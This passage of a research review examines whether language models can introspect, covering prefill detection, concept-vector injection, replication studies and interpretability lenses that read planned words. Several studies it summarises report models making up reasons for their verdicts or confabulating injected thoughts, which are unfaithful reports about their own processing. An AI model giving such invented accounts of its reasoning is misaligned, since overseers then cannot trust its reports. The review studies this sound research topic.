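- The model had freely chosen a food and correctly reported no prefill. After the swap to the haggis request, it could report one. This worked in all eight subject areas for at least one timing of the swap.
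- The researchers had started the answer with "Haggis is", and the model had correctly reported a prefill. After the swap, it no longer did. They tested this in the five areas where short prefills were reliably detected. The probability of reporting a prefill fell from 0.56–0.99 to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the positions of the user's words and compares its answer with that topic. But the swap also changes what the user seems to have asked. If the request appears to be about haggis and the answer is about pizza, the answer looks wrong whether or not the model had planned a topic. The experiment shows that the model uses the stored request, which might or might not include a plan. A better test would change only the representation of the topic and leave the request alone.

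The same work gives some evidence that models respond differently to their own text even when nobody asks about it. The measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p

which is low when the model is confident. Five chat models each had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading answers by the other four. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion.

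The researchers followed only one model, OLMo 3 32B, through its training stages. The difference was essentially absent after basic training and appeared once the model had trained on example responses, at first only for text in the assistant's turn. Because later training usually covers only the assistant's words, this result weakens the argument that models have no reason to treat any text as their own.

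Llama's explicit verdict about prefills seems to rely on something other than the directions that represent entropy and surprise. The researchers split the effect of the swap into one part along those directions and another containing everything else. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the second had the full effect. A model may therefore use one computation to register that a text isn't its own and another to answer when someone asks.

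### Do the results hold up in other models?

The closest attempt to repeat the "bread" experiment did not reproduce its result. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a picture, filled in its answer to a question about the main object, and asked whether it had intended that answer. It accepted 97% of correct answers and rejected 99% of unrelated ones. When they added the vector for the unrelated word beforehand, the model accepted that word in at most 1.3% of trials.

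This was a brief test on a different model, and its task makes checking earlier activations less useful. Gemma could reject "pizza" just by comparing the word with the picture of a dog, whereas a sentence about a painting has no particular word as its right response.

Most other follow-ups concern another experiment in Lindsey's paper, in which the experimenter adds a concept vector on some trials and asks whether the model notices an injected "thought". When the vector was added at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector. This test helps show how far we can trust models' reports about their activations, although it doesn't cover intentions.

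Results in open models vary widely. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many prompts, and attribute the ability largely to post-training. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. Gemma 3 27B did better than Opus 4.1, though with a different prompt and scoring. According to Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, it correctly named the concept as an injected thought in 34.7% of trials with a blank picture, but in 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object.

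Models can also notice that something is unusual and then make up what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found this in large open models, which could detect an injected concept even when they couldn't reliably identify it. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) likewise describes the ability as partial and finds that it depends on the layer. When Lindsey injected a random vector, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "water", followed no obvious pattern.

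Gemma's reports depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With one rephrased prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures when there was none, naming associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. At the highest of three injection strengths, it made the opposite mistake, reporting the injected object as visible in the blank picture 51% of the time.

*Introspection or entropy?* raises a more basic objection, based on 14 open models. An injected vector may shift a model's answers between "yes" and "no" in general, by an amount that depends on the model's initial confidence. Lindsey tested for this with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But if a model is almost certain of "no", the probability of "yes" could rise without changing the answer. Comparing the probabilities would reveal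 such a shift.

This objection is weaker against the "bread" experiment. A general push towards "yes" should also occur with the vector for another word, or with the right vector added after the reply. There is also evidence that some models can locate a change in their activations. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), small open models had to say which of ten positions the experimenters had altered. When the experimenters put odd words into the text instead, the models located them at most about 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Unusual words alone therefore can't explain the models' success at locating changed activations.

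A model can also base its report on what it has already written. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" into a late layer of Opus 4.1, the model began by denying that it noticed anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial, and then reported an injected thought. Lindsey doesn't count such cases as successes, because the model could have inferred the thought from the word it had just written.

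### What a model can put into words

Even if a model can consult its activations, it may be able to describe only some of what they contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies this with the Jacobian lens, the tool that showed "fight" at the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's line about a soldier. Each direction in the lens stands for one token, and the strongest directions at any point give a short list of words the model is ready to use.

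The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers. As the model counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

The paper compares these contents to a theory of the human brain. In global workspace theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing outside awareness, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where it can be used for reasoning and speech. In the language models, only a few of the lens directions are strongly active at a time, and most of the models' features lie outside them. The researchers don't claim that the models share the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

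Besides swapping "fight" for "light", the researchers suppressed the most active directions. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it did much worse at complex reasoning. Much of what a model does therefore doesn't depend on the contents it is ready to put into words.

This could explain why Haiku described its addition so badly, if the features for rough sizes and last digits belong to the automatic part. But the lens can't easily settle whether they do, because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and "something near 36 plus something near 60" doesn't. The method also selects directions because they lead to words, so we should expect models to be able to report them. The finding that the same directions matter for reasoning is more informative.

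A training experiment in the paper suggests that teaching a model to say something can change how it acts, even when it doesn't say it. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour. After the training, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those situations, and suppressing these representations removed most of the improvement.

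The lens also showed the word "BUT" when the researchers prefilled Claude's response with text that went against its preferences. Claude seems to register the conflict before anyone asks whether it intended the response.

### Can a model recall a word it planned?

None of these experiments tests whether a model can accurately report a word it planned well in advance. The "bread" experiment concerns a one-word reply due immediately, and the Llama experiment concerns the general topic of an answer. The "fight" experiment involves a planned word, but the researchers changed the word without asking the model about its plan. Since the lens could read "fight", the model may have been able to report it.

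Asking a model what it intended wouldn't show whether it recalls the intention or invents it. If a user interrupts a poem and asks for the planned rhyme, the model could work out a likely ending on the spot, much as models in guessing games may not choose an object until asked to reveal it. If the user asks after the poem is finished, the model can read the rhyme from the text.

Researchers could combine the "bread" experiment with the carrot couplet. They would keep the finished couplet, ending in "rabbit", in the text, but replace the "rabbit" features at the line break with the one for "green". They would then ask Claude which ending it had planned before starting the second line. If it answered "green", it must have used the altered activations, because the text points to "rabbit". If it answered "rabbit", it may have relied on the text, or the plan may exist in a form that it can't report.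 Any reason it gave for choosing the word would need a separate test, since Opus 4.1 invented reasons even when its verdict depended on earlier activations.
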